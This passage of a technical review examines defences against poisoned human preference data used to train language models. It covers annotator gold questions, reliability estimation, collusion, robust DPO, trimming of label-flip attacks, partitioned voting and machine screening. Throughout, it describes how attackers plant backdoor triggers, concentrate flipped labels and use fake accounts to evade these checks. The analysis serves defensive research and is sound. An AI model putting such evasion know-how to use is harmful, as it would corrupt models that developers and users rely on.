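Suppose careful annotators give the official answer to a gold question 95% of the time, while people who click at random give it half the time. With seven questions and a pass mark of six, about 96% of the careful annotators pass and about 6% of the random clickers do. If careful annotators give the official answer only 60% of the time, as they might when two replies are almost equally good, separating the groups this well takes about 265 questions.

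In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) therefore recommend test questions that have very certain answers and look like ordinary tasks, since annotators who can spot a test can save their effort for it. In experiments on Prolific, questions chosen this way revealed annotators' behaviour better than standard attention checks.

Liu and colleagues also analysed a contract that pays annotators a bonus for passing a test of g questions. If annotators behaved the same way whatever the test, the chance of misjudging them would fall exponentially with g. But annotators adjust their effort to the test, so the result improves only at a rate of 1/√(g log g). Going from 100 questions to 10,000 improves it about 14-fold.

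An expert can write the answers to the gold questions once, but every contributor has to be tested on them. Giving 20 gold questions to each of 100 annotators costs at least $2,000 at Lambert's prices. Volunteers are harder to test. Arena users in the leaderboard simulations cast 3.5 votes each on average, so most would leave before finishing seven questions.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), another study of how to monitor preference annotators, assumes that they mean no harm and are only saving effort. To catch a targeted attacker who answers honestly when tested, a gold question would have to contain the trigger, which the developer doesn't know.

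### Estimating reliability without known answers

If several people label the same items, a developer can estimate how reliable each person is from how often they agree with the others. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, introduced the standard method for medical records, where nobody knows the patient's true condition for certain. For preference labels, it works as follows:

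1. For each comparison i, use the shares of the vote as a first estimate of γ_i(t), the probability that the true answer is t.
2. For each annotator j, estimate C_j(t, y), the chance that they give label y when the true answer is t. This is the sum of γ_i(t) over the comparisons they labelled y, divided by the sum over all the comparisons they labelled. Also set π(t), the overall frequency of answer t, to the average of γ_i(t).
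3. Recalculate γ_i(t) as π(t) multiplied by C_j(t, y) for every label y that comparison i received, then rescale so that the probabilities of the possible answers add up to one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Suppose annotators A, B and C label the same 200 comparisons. All three agree on 93 of them, C disagrees with the other two on 63, B does on 23, and A does on 21. To simplify the calculation, assume that both answers are equally common and that each annotator is equally accurate on both.

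| Annotator | Agreement with the majority | Estimated accuracy after one more round | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89.5% | 88% | 90% |
| B | 88.5% | 87% | 85% |
| C | 68.5% | 62% | 60% |

Agreement with the majority overstates C's accuracy, because C's own vote often helps form that majority. The final estimates correct for this. According to them, A has a 51% chance of being right when A disagrees with both B and C, so one good annotator slightly outweighs two weaker ones.

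The same 200 comparisons would fit equally well if the correct answer to each were reversed and the annotators were right 10%, 15% and 40% of the time. The method avoids this solution by starting from the majority vote, so if most annotators lie in the same direction, it starts from wrong answers.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied the method to preference data and allowed ties as a third answer. On MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons labelled by 227 annotators, the method classed 29% of comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under a simple vote. DPO can't use ties, so the method discarded 1,753 more comparisons than the vote did. They also gave more weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators agreed. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user questions, Llama 3 8B's win rate rose from 43.7% to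 46.6%, but Qwen2.5 7B's fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

The lowest reliability scores mostly belonged to annotators with too few labels for a stable estimate. An attacker who spreads false labels over many fresh accounts would produce many such cases. The second dataset in the study, HelpSteer2, didn't identify its annotators, so the researchers had to treat all annotators listed in the same position as one person.

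Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, built reliability into the Bradley-Terry formula. Each worker has a reliability b between −1 and 1, and

P(worker prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(r(A) − r(B))))

An ideal worker has b = 1, a random clicker has b = 0, and someone who reverses every answer has b = −1. A consistent liar therefore provides useful information once the algorithm has estimated a negative b.

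They tested the new method on 250,249 judgments of which of two faces looked older. On the original data, it took about seven seconds, needed no expert labour, and ordered 79.2% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.0% for ordinary Bradley-Terry. The difference may have been small because the dataset's makers had already removed people who failed gold questions. They then added artificial bad workers until these made up 44% of the workforce. Methods that estimated reliability held up best, while ordinary Bradley-Terry became much less accurate.

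Each artificial worker clicked at random, favoured the same side, or reversed its answers throughout. An attacker who lies about only a few items would be much harder to recognise.

### How many labels each item needs

Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, calculated how many labels a developer needs to buy for each item. Their model covers questions with two possible answers. If p is the probability that a worker answers correctly, the quality of the crowd is

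q = average of (2p − 1)²

If 30% of workers are always right and the rest click at random, q is 0.3. The developer assigns items to workers at random. An algorithm then alternates between estimating the correct answers, with each worker's answers weighted by a reliability score, and raising the scores of workers whose answers match those estimates.

For a large enough set of items, Karger and colleagues proved that

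(32/q) · ln(2/f)

labels per item are enough to keep the share of wrong answers below f. If the developer assigns all the items in advance, no method can guarantee this with fewer than (1/2q) · ln(1/(2f)) labels. With q = 0.3 and f = 5%, the two formulas give about 393 and 4, so they say more about how the cost grows than about how many labels to buy. In an experiment with 28 Mechanical Turk workers who compared colours, the algorithm began to beat majority voting at about eight labels per item.

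The method's advantage grows as the crowd gets worse. If q falls to a tenth of its value, the algorithm needs about ten times as many labels, whereas majority voting can need a hundred times as many. But the algorithm needs at least 1 + 1/q answers from each worker to estimate their reliability, or five when q is 0.3. With too few answers per worker, it can also need a hundred times as many labels.

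The number of labels per item doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, so the total cost grows in proportion to the number of items. At $1 a label, eight labels for each of a million items cost $8 million. Choosing later assignments based on earlier answers doesn't change how this cost grows in the worst case, as long as workers come and go. A lasting record of each worker's reliability could help, but Karger and colleagues point out that a worker can always start again with a new account.

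### Why collusion breaks these methods

Repeated labels help because independent mistakes tend to cancel out, but workers who collude all make the same mistake. Suppose honest workers are right 80% of the time and 30% of accounts agree to give the wrong answer on one item. A random label is then wrong 44% of the time, so the majority will still be right with enough labels. If more than 37.5% of accounts collude, a random label is probably wrong, and adding labels makes a wrong majority more likely. If honest workers are right only 73% of the time, that limit falls to about 32%.

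Weighting annotators by their estimated reliability can make a targeted attack easier. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains that the Dawid-Skene method assumes annotators behave consistently and make independent errors. In the simple case with two answers, the method gives an annotator with accuracy p a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)). An attacker who has been 95% accurate on ordinary items gets a weight of 2.94, while an honest annotator who is 80% accurate gets 1.39. The attacker can therefore outvote two such honest annotators on the targeted item, although a simple majority vote would have rejected the false answer.

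### Using an expert to choose between groups

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) studies how to use crowd workers' ratings to select the best share β of a set of items that other people have produced, such as written answers. The average quality of the selected items, on a scale from 0 to 1, should be at most ε below that of the ideal selection. A share α of the workers is reliable. The paper makes no assumptions about how the dishonest workers behave, so they may collude with full knowledge of what the reliable workers do, even if they form the majority.

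When reliable workers are in the minority, their ratings alone can't solve the problem. Attackers could copy the reliable group's behaviour exactly but shuffle the items, so that both groups would look equally consistent. An expert has to break the tie by rating a small random sample. The procedure has five steps:

1. Assign items to workers at random, and put the ratings in a table with one row per worker and one column per item. Most cells stay empty.
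2. Have the expert rate a random sample of items after the workers have finished, so that attackers can't adapt to the expert's choices.
3. Calculate a shortlist of items for every worker. The shortlists should match the ratings as closely as possible, but each may contain at most a share β of the items, and together they may contain only a limited variety of patterns.
4. Score every shortlist against the expert's ratings, keep the best-scoring share α of them, and average those.
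5. Turn the average into a final selection by a random draw that favours items with high averages. Repeat the draw if a second set of expert ratings shows that the selection is clearly worse than the average it came from.

The limit on variety in step 3 makes the method work. Two workers will almost never have rated the same item in a large dataset, so the algorithm can't compare them directly. But reliable workers roughly agree about which items are good, and their complete shortlists would be nearly identical. The algorithm therefore looks for a table made of a few patterns, each repeated in many rows. Mathematically, it limits the table's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values, to

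(2/(αε)) · √(αβ × workers × items)

The nuclear norm stands in for the number of independent patterns and keeps the optimisation convex.

Attackers can create rival rating patterns, but if a fraction α of workers is reliable, there can be at most 1/α separate groups as large as the reliable one. Suppose workers form five equal groups, one of them reliable, and each group promotes a different 10,000 of 50,000 items. If the expert rates 100 random items, about 20 will be on each group's shortlist. If the reliable group's shortlist has an average quality of 0.9 and the others 0.5, 20 ratings per shortlist are usually enough to tell them apart. With 5 million items divided in the same proportions, the expert would still need only about 100 ratings, because about 20 would still fall on each shortlist.

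The cap on each shortlist prevents another attack. Without it, if only 10% of items are good, a spammer who rates half of all items highly could have more influence than an honest worker who praises only the good ones.

Attackers can still distort the honest shortlists a little, because all the rows share the limit on variety. Most of the proof shows that this distortion stays small if the workers supply enough ratings.

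### The expert's bill and the crowd's bill

If there are at least as many items as workers, the procedure succeeds with probability 1 − δ when

expert ratings ≥ c₁ · log(1/(αβεδ)) / (βε²)

ratings per worker ≥ c₂ · (log³(1/δ) / (βα³ε⁴)) · (items / workers)

where c₁ and c₂ are constants that the proof leaves unspecified. The expert's work doesn't grow with the number of items or workers, and a worker's load doesn't grow if both numbers rise together. The table ignores the constants and logarithms, and assumes equal numbers of items and workers and that the aim is to select the best half.

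| Reliable share (α) | Quality allowance (ε) | Expert ratings | Ratings per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.2 | 50 | 2,400 |
| 80% | 0.1 | 200 | 39,000 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 200 | 160,000 |
| 20% | 0.1 | 200 | 2.5 million |
| 80% | 0.01 | 20,000 | 391 million |

At three to five minutes each, 200 expert ratings take 10 to 17 hours. Each worker's matching 39,000 ratings would take about 2,000 to 3,300 hours, or at least a year of full-time work. Each item also receives 39,000 ratings, which would cost $39,000 at $1 a rating.

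Having fewer workers doesn't help, because each then has to rate more items. A worker rates an item only once, so 39,000 ratings per item require at least 39,000 workers. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a team of 100 annotators, however small the dataset.

The algorithm may need far fewer ratings in practice than the proof requires. Steinhardt and colleagues think the bound on ratings per worker can be improved. They suggest that the true requirement might be closer to log(1/α) / (min(α, β) · ε²), which gives about 45 ratings per worker instead of 39,000, but they leave this as an open question. They also show that the amount of expert checking is already close to the minimum when α is no larger than β, so it can't be reduced as much.

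*Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2021) presents an algorithm for a narrower task, learning a rule that sorts items into two classes. The number of expert checks and the average number of labels per item both stay constant as the dataset grows, even if 80% of workers are adversarial. If the reliable 20% make mistakes 1% of the time, at most 80.2% of workers will give the same wrong answer, all the adversaries plus the few reliable workers who err. The algorithm can therefore trust any larger majority. It sends some of the other items to the expert and removes the workers who got them wrong, so adversaries have to answer truthfully to stay in the pool.

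The proof requires honest workers' error rate to be below α/16, which is 1.25% when a fifth of workers are reliable and 6.25% when all of them are. OpenAI's contractors disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons, so preference labels fall well outside this guarantee.

*A Data Prism* (2017) allows an even smaller share of reliable workers. If each reliable worker judges ten random items without error, a constant number of known answers is enough even when only slightly more than one worker in 1,024 is reliable. But the number of workers must exceed the number of items raised to the tenth power, so 1,000 items would require more than 10³⁰ workers.

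### Guessing how many workers are honest

The developer has to choose α, the assumed fraction of reliable workers, before running Steinhardt and colleagues' algorithm. If the developer assumes that 80% of workers are reliable when only half are, the algorithm keeps more shortlists than there are reliable workers, and its guarantee no longer applies. A lower α is safer, but halving it multiplies the number of ratings needed by eight.

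False identities make α harder to guess, because it is a share of accounts rather than people. Suppose a service has 100,000 honest accounts and 25,000 false ones, so α is 80%. An attacker who adds 75,000 accounts at $0.26 each spends $19,500 and reduces α to 50%. A developer who notices the change then needs 160,000 ratings for each item instead of 39,000. The expert's work barely increases, so almost all of the added burden falls on the crowd and whoever pays it.

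### When honest people disagree

The method allows some reliable workers to be harsher than others, but all reliable workers must rank the items in roughly the same order as the expert. It needs more ratings when workers are noisy. If their yes-or-no ratings match the expert's only 73% of the time, reaching the same final quality takes about 2.5 times as many expert ratings and six times as many worker ratings as when their ratings match the expert's on average.

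Real differences in taste are a more serious problem. Suppose 60% of honest workers like short answers, 40% like detailed ones, and the expert shares the minority's taste. With α set to 40%, the algorithm would select detailed answers and treat the majority as unreliable. An expert can help distinguish honest workers from liars, but here the expert would only be choosing which honest workers' preferences count.

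*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) questions the assumption that combining annotators' conflicting answers recovers a true signal, since some answers reflect no real preference. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that Bai and colleagues chose not to filter Anthropic's crowdworkers by agreement. They hoped diverse data would be as good a use of money as a smaller dataset with more checking.

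### Small attacks within the allowance

The guarantee limits the average loss of quality, so it may not prevent a small attack. If the algorithm selects 500,000 items from a million with ε set to 0.1, as many as 50,000 of the selected items could be worthless. An attack that needs only 250 poisoned items would use 0.5% of that allowance.

To rule out such an attack, the developer has to reduce ε until 250 bad items would exceed the allowance. With k poisoned items among n, that means setting ε to k/(βn), and the expert's bill becomes

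1/(βε²) = βn²/k²

The expert's work then grows with the square of the dataset's size. The table again omits constants and logarithms and assumes the algorithm selects half of the items. The last column gives the size of a random audit for the same 250 items.

| Items (n) | Allowance needed (ε) | Expert ratings | Random audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 800 | 120 |
| 100,000 | 0.005 | 80,000 | 1,200 |
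| 1 million | 0.0005 | 8 million | 12,000 |

Auditing is easier because it only requires finding one poisoned item, rather than keeping the whole group out of the selection. But for datasets of more than about 125,000 items, the formula requires more expert ratings than there are items, so the expert might as well check everything.

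## Training methods that tolerate wrong labels

If developers can train the model so that wrong labels affect it less, they don't have to find the poisoned items. Methods for doing this usually need no expert checking and often need little extra computing. But many are meant for random mistakes, and one of these made a deliberate attack far more damaging.

### Correcting for random flips

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every preference label has the same probability ε, below one half, of being randomly flipped. Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits a label. They looked for a loss whose average over the random flips equals the loss under the correct label.

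Let L(given) be the DPO loss under the recorded label and L(reversed) the loss under the opposite one, and try the combination a · L(given) + b · L(reversed). The recorded label is correct with probability 1 − ε. On average, the correct label's loss therefore gets a weight of a(1 − ε) + bε, and the wrong label's loss gets a weight of aε + b(1 − ε). The first weight has to be 1 and the second 0, which gives

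corrected loss = [(1 − ε) · L(given) − ε · L(reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose answer A is better, the model gives it an 88% chance of being preferred, and the share of wrong labels, ε, is 20%. The ordinary loss is 0.13 if the label favours A and 2.13 if it favours B. The corrected loss is −0.54 and 2.79 respectively. Four labels in five are correct, so the corrected loss averages 0.8 × (−0.54) + 0.2 × 2.79 = 0.13, which is the ordinary loss for the correct label.

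The correction also changes how hard each label pushes the model. In ordinary DPO, four correct labels like these each raise A's lead by 0.12, while one flipped label lowers it by 0.88, so the lead shrinks. Robust DPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε), here 0.33, to the size of every push. The four correct labels then raise the lead by 1.81 in total and the flipped one lowers it by 1.21, so the lead grows. Because the flipped label also pushes harder than before, the method works only when correct labels outnumber flipped ones on similar comparisons.

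The added computation is negligible beside the training. The reversed loss equals the given loss plus the score gap in favour of the recorded choice, which DPO already calculates. Each item therefore needs a few extra arithmetic operations and no extra run of the language model, so the added work grows in proportion to n.

The larger drawback is that training needs more data. Under simplifying assumptions, Chowdhury and colleagues' bound implies that matching the result from clean labels takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many noisy ones.

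| Flip rate (ε) | Added to each push | Labels needed, compared with clean ones |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 0.33 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.75 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 2 | 25 times |
| 45% | 4.5 | 100 times |
| 49% | 24.5 | 2,500 times |

Near 50%, the correction becomes unstable because it adds large pushes in opposite directions that must nearly cancel. At exactly 50%, the labels carry no information and the formula divides by zero.

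OpenAI's contractors gave the same answer 72.6% of the time. If all their disagreement came from independent random errors, each contractor would be wrong about 16% of the time, and the developer would need 2.2 times as many labels. But some of the disagreement reflects taste, so the true error rate is hard to know. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing ε by trying several values on data held out from training.

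In their main test, they trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, using 10,000 comparisons with 40% of the labels flipped at random. A sentiment classifier gave the reviews an average score of 0.99 with robust DPO, the same as with clean labels, and 0.88 with ordinary DPO. Applying the same correction to a reward model raised the score after PPO from 0.78 to 0.94. They had removed close comparisons beforehand, so every original label was clear, which is rarely true of human feedback.

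### Why chosen errors don't average out

For random flips, Chowdhury and colleagues proved that the error in the trained model's weights is at most proportional to

√(d/n) / (1 − 2ε)

where d is the number of weights in a simplified model with fixed features. A hundred times as much data cuts this bound tenfold, even if the flip rate stays the same.

An attacker can concentrate the errors on one subject. If a dataset covers 100 subjects equally and the attacker controls 0.5% of the items, putting them all in one subject lets the attacker supply half of the judgments about it, and the developer can't tell which half is honest. The same is true of a dataset a hundred times larger if the attacker still controls 0.5% of the items.

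Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used this kind of argument to prove a limit on all algorithms that learn from a fixed record of past actions and numerical rewards. If an attacker can alter a share ε of the record, the worst-case loss of performance is at least proportional to the product of ε, the number of features and the number of steps in the task. This holds even if the attacker changes only the rewards, and even if the learner has unlimited data.

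*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) extended this work to preference labels. The assumed attacker sees the whole dataset and can change both the answers and the labels in a share ε of comparisons. The defence fits a reward model, sets aside the share ε of comparisons that the model fits worst, refits the model on the rest, and repeats until the fit stops improving. The versions for datasets with gaps then look for behaviour that does well even under the least favourable plausible reward model.

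For most of their results, the remaining loss has the form

g(ε) + c/√n

where c is a constant. The second term vanishes as the data grow, but g(ε) is a floor that more data doesn't remove. If the data cover every relevant feature well, g is almost proportional to ε. Under weaker conditions it is proportional to √ε or to the fourth root of ε. Cutting the attacker's share from 1% to 0.01% would therefore lower the floor about 100-fold, 10-fold or only 3-fold.

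The table shows the most favourable case, with g(ε) = ε and c = 1 for illustration.

| Items (n) | No attacker | Attacker holds 1% of items | Attacker holds 250 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.035 |
| 1 million | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.00125 |
| 100 million | 0.0001 | 0.0101 | 0.0001 |

If an attacker corrupts a fixed share of the labels, enlarging the dataset soon stops helping, but if the attacker corrupts a fixed number, the effect fades as the dataset grows. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives a bound with the same pattern, in which the error due to the attack is proportional to the total amount of corruption divided by the dataset size n.

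But these bounds limit the loss of average performance, which a backdoor barely affects. The strongest guarantees also fail for a rare trigger. Zhang and colleagues note that their guarantee becomes meaningless once the attacker's share of the data exceeds a measure of how well the data cover the least common feature. Honest items contain no evidence about a trigger that only the attacker uses, so even 250 poisoned items in 100 million would exceed that limit.

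The computation Mandal and colleagues' method needs can also grow quickly as the share of data assumed to be poisoned, ε, shrinks. Leaving out constants, the fitting stage takes at most 1/ε² rounds, each of which uses the whole dataset. Whatever the dataset's size, that limit is 10,000 rounds if the defender assumes 1% of the data is poisoned, and 16 million if the defender assumes 250 items in a million are. Real runs would probably stop much sooner, but the researchers tested the method only on simulated grid worlds. A single round of similar filtering left most of RankPoison's effect on answer length in place.

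### Removing the comparisons with the most influence

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, from October 2026, addresses deliberate flips. The attacker may flip up to K labels in a fixed dataset but can't change the prompts or answers. The defender sees only the resulting dataset and the limit K, and has no trusted labels. The defender aims to train a model close to the one that ordinary DPO would have produced from clean data.

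With fixed features, flipping a label shifts the training gradient by β times the distance between the features of the two answers. The size of the shift is the same whichever answer the label favours, so an attacker can't hide a comparison's influence by flipping its label. The defender calculates this size for every comparison and removes the K comparisons with the largest values, without trying to guess which labels are false. Alternatively, the defender can keep those comparisons but give them less weight.

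If S is the sum of the K highest scores and δ is the highest score left after trimming, the attack and the defence together can shift the gradient by at most

(Kδ + S)/n + Kδ/(n − K)

The first term accounts for the honest data lost in trimming, and the second for flipped labels that trimming misses. As n grows, this bound shrinks if K stays fixed but levels off if K is a fixed share of n.

The bound doesn't prove that trimming helps. Suppose the defender removes 1,000 of 100,000 comparisons, their scores average 1.5, and the highest remaining score is 1. The bound is then 0.035, whereas with ordinary DPO, flipping the 1,000 most influential labels could shift the gradient by at most S/n, or 0.015. The bound for trimming is larger because it assumes that removing honest comparisons does as much harm as possible, so only experiments can show whether trimming is worthwhile.

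The researchers used 160,000 comparisons from Reddit and flipped 30% of the labels, which they describe as a severe stress test. They compared the finished models' choices among 100 candidate answers with those of a model trained on clean labels. The table gives the difference as a KL divergence, which is zero when the choices match exactly. The penalty in the last two rows discourages the model from moving far from its starting weights.

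| Method | No attack | Random flips | Most influential labels flipped | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Robust DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trimming | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Ordinary DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

Robust DPO did best against random flips and worst against the targeted attack, even though the researchers gave it the correct flip rate both times. At a flip rate of 30%, it adds 0.75 to the weight of each label's gradient, including the gradients of false labels. When the attacker concentrates the false labels in one direction, there are too few correct labels opposing them to cancel the added weight.

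Trimming worked very well when the attacker flipped exactly the labels that trimming removes. The targeted attack chose its flips to steer the model towards a particular goal, and trimming discarded only 42% of them. It also discarded nearly 28,000 honest comparisons, and a quarter of the remaining data was still poisoned. Most of the improvement in the last column came from the penalty, which ordinary DPO can also use. Adding trimming reduced the remaining difference by a further 9%. Two older methods designed for changes in the population of users did slightly better, at 0.103 and 0.107, but they produced a difference of about 0.09 even without an attack.

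Against smaller attacks, the defence can do more harm than the attack itself. In a test on 6,000 comparisons from Anthropic's dataset, a targeted attack on 5% of the labels caused a divergence of 0.015 with ordinary DPO and 0.039 with trimming and the penalty. When the attack covered 30% of the labels, the defence reduced the divergence from 0.120 to 0.071. These divergences were calculated over only two candidate answers, so they aren't comparable with the table.

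The defender also has to choose K. If K is too low, the guarantee no longer applies. If the defender sets K to 48,000 and nobody has attacked, trimming still causes a difference of 0.018.

Trimming takes very little computation. The defender calculates and sorts the scores once, before training, so the work grows only slightly faster than n. But the guarantee covers only models with fixed features. In a full language model, a label's influence changes during training, and the researchers tested nothing more complex than a small neural network on top of fixed features. In that test, trimming with the penalty again beat the penalty alone (0.115 against 0.141).

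### Voting among separately trained models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits each training item's influence by using it to train only one of many models. A fixed rule assigns each item to a group according to the item's own content, so adding a poisoned item can't move other items to different groups. The developer trains one model on each group, and the models vote on every new question.

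A poisoned item can change at most one model's vote. If that vote moves from the leading answer to the runner-up, the margin falls by two, so a margin of g votes withstands about g/2 poisoned items, whatever they contain. Withstanding 250 poisoned items requires a margin above 500. If there are two possible answers and 1,000 models, at least 751 models must agree. With fewer than 501 models, even a unanimous vote has too small a margin.

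In the basic version, flipping a label counts as two changes, because it removes one item and adds another that may belong to a different group. Levine and Feizi avoid this in a version for label flips by ignoring labels when assigning items to groups. Their proof also requires repeatable training, with a fixed order of items and fixed random seeds.

They tested the method on images. With 60,000 handwritten digits split among 1,200 models, the vote was right 95.9% of the time, compared with 77% for a single model. For at least half of the test images, the vote was guaranteed to stay correct if up to 448 training images were added or removed. The results were much worse for 50,000 photographs of animals and vehicles. With 50 models, the vote was right 70% of the time and the guarantee covered only nine changes. With 250 models, accuracy fell to 56% and the guarantee to five changes, because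 each model had too little data to learn from.

The results were far better when the attacker could only flip labels. All the models could then share features learned from the unlabelled photographs, and the combined vote of 1,000 models was correct 89% of the time. Their guarantee covered 392 flips. Preference training resembles this case when contractors only judge answers, since all the models can start from the same language model.

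The guarantee can grow with the dataset if the groups stay the same size. Suppose 10,000 comparisons are enough to train a useful model, and the leading answer wins by 60% of the votes.

| Items (n) | Models | Margin | Poisoned items withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | 60 | About 30 |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 600 | About 300 |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 6,000 | About 3,000 |

An attack with 250 poisoned items would defeat the guarantee for a dataset of one million items but not for one of ten million. But the tolerated share stays at 0.003%, so an attack that controls 1% of the data exceeds it at every size. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that no defence can do fundamentally better. Under the conjecture, if the most efficient learner needs q clean items to predict accurately, the number of poisoned items that a dataset of n items can tolerate is at most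 proportional to n/q.

The same argument works for contributors. If the developer sends everything from one account to the same model, a dishonest contributor with one account can change only one vote, however many items they supply. An attacker could respond by buying more accounts.

Training all the models takes roughly as much computation as training one model on the whole dataset, because each item goes to only one of them. Each extra model adds some start-up time. Levine and Feizi's digit models took about 7 hours to train on one graphics processor when there were 1,200 of them and 13.5 hours when there were 3,000. Most of the added computation comes after training, because every model has to answer every question. A thousand separate language models with 7 billion parameters each would take up about 14 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, and producing one answer would take a thousand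 times as much computation as with a single model. The cost of serving each answer would rise in proportion to n, which makes the method impractical for a chat service.

A developer could limit the vote to reward models, which would confine the extra cost to training. But the guarantee is weak for close comparisons, which are also the ones on which honest people tend to disagree. If 55% of 1,000 reward models prefer one answer, the margin is 100 votes, and 50 poisoned items could reverse the result.

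Smaller groups of models can still help in practice. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) trained 20 copies of a language model with about a billion parameters, each on a separate part of a preference dataset, and had them vote on each token. It poisoned 10% of the data using the PoisonBench attack, which makes a model mention a chosen name. For the name "Trump", the attack succeeded 35.7% of the time against a single model and 1.5% of the time against the group. By Levine and Feizi's rule, 20 models can guarantee protection against at most ten poisoned items, so an attack designed to beat the vote might succeed much more often.

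## Screening every item by machine and testing the trained model

A random audit covers only a small sample because human checkers are expensive. A machine can screen every item in the dataset, so the developer pays people to read only the items it flags.

### Asking a language model

The usual method checks one comparison at a time. The developer gives a language model the prompt and the two answers in random order and asks it to score both. If the answer the person rejected gets the higher score, the screen flags the label. The developer can then remove the comparison, reverse its label or send it to a human checker.

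In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data. They trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on each cleaned dataset and scored each trained model's answers with a separate reward model. The table shows the average scores for methods that used either GPT-4o as a single judge or a committee of six public reward models. Higher is better.

| Method | Anthropic's dataset | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
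|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| One judge, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| One judge, reverse | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Committee majority, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Committee majority, reverse | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

Removing the labels that most of the committee rejected gave the best score on all four datasets. Reversing labels on a single judge's advice made the model worse every time. The committee may have had an advantage because the scoring was done by another reward model, which could share the committee's preferences. Yeh and Li studied ordinary errors and disagreements, so their results don't show how much deliberate poisoning any of these methods would catch.

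### Measuring what each item did to the model

An influence function estimates how the trained model would change if one training item counted slightly more. The developer needs a small set of trusted comparisons, and the score of item i is

influence = −∇L · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓᵢ

Here ∇L measures how the loss on the trusted set changes with each of the model's weights, and ∇ℓᵢ measures the same for the loss on item i. H measures how sharply the loss on the training data as a whole rises as the weights move away from their trained values. A positive score means the item makes the model worse on the trusted set.

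Suppose the model has a single weight. Raising it would lower the trusted loss at a rate of 0.5 and raise the item's loss at a rate of 0.8, so training on the item would lower the weight and raise the trusted loss. If H is 2, the influence is −(−0.5) × ½ × 0.8 = 0.2, and the screen would treat the item as suspicious.

Min, Lee and colleagues tested this on reward models in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025). They took 15,000 of Anthropic's comparisons and flipped 6.56% of the labels so that the longer answer won. In a second test, they flipped 4.17% to favour the more sycophantic answer. Their trusted sets contained 2,629 comparisons where people preferred the shorter answer and 171 where people preferred the less sycophantic one.

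A flipped label got a higher score than an honest one 80% of the time in the length test and 71% of the time in the sycophancy test, compared with 50% for guessing. To catch 80% of the flipped labels, the screen also had to flag 34% of the honest labels in the length test and 51% in the sycophancy test. It still caught more flipped labels than GPT-4o did at the same false-alarm rate.

The method also found mistakes that nobody had planted. When people reviewed the 100 most suspicious labels in the original data, they judged 47 to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random.

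Most of the computing time goes to the gradient ∇ℓᵢ, which takes one pass through the model for every item. Each gradient had 42 million numbers, and storing 100,000 gradients would have taken 15.6 terabytes. Min and colleagues shuffled each gradient's numbers, gave them random signs and added them up in about 65,000 groups, which reduced the total to 24 gigabytes. Compressing the gradients took 11.1 hours, and calculating all the scores then took 92 seconds. At that rate, a million items would take 111 hours and 100 million would take 11,100 hours. If a graphics processor costs $2 an hour, those runs would cost about $220 and $22,000.

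As few as 50 trusted comparisons were enough, but they had to include examples of the right problem. When the trusted set came from a different dataset, the 80% fell to 62%. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker wants can't choose a suitable set.

A backdoor makes poisoned items even harder to find with influence scores. In the toy reward model with gap = a + c · t, training can fit the poisoned items by changing only c, the effect of the trigger. Trusted comparisons without the trigger depend only on a, so a poisoned item's influence score is close to zero, no matter how much harm it does when someone types the trigger.

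### Why most flagged items are honest

Suppose a dataset of a million items contains 250 poisoned ones, and a screen catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the clean items. It flags 225 poisoned items and about 10,000 clean ones, so only 2.2% of the flagged items are poisoned.

This is still much better than a random audit. Reading 12,000 random items finds three poisoned ones on average, while reading the 10,200 flagged items finds up to 225. A developer who only wants a 95% chance of finding at least one can read about 136 random items from the flagged list, which takes 7 to 11 hours instead of 600 to 1,000. These figures again assume that the human checker recognises a poisoned item on seeing it.

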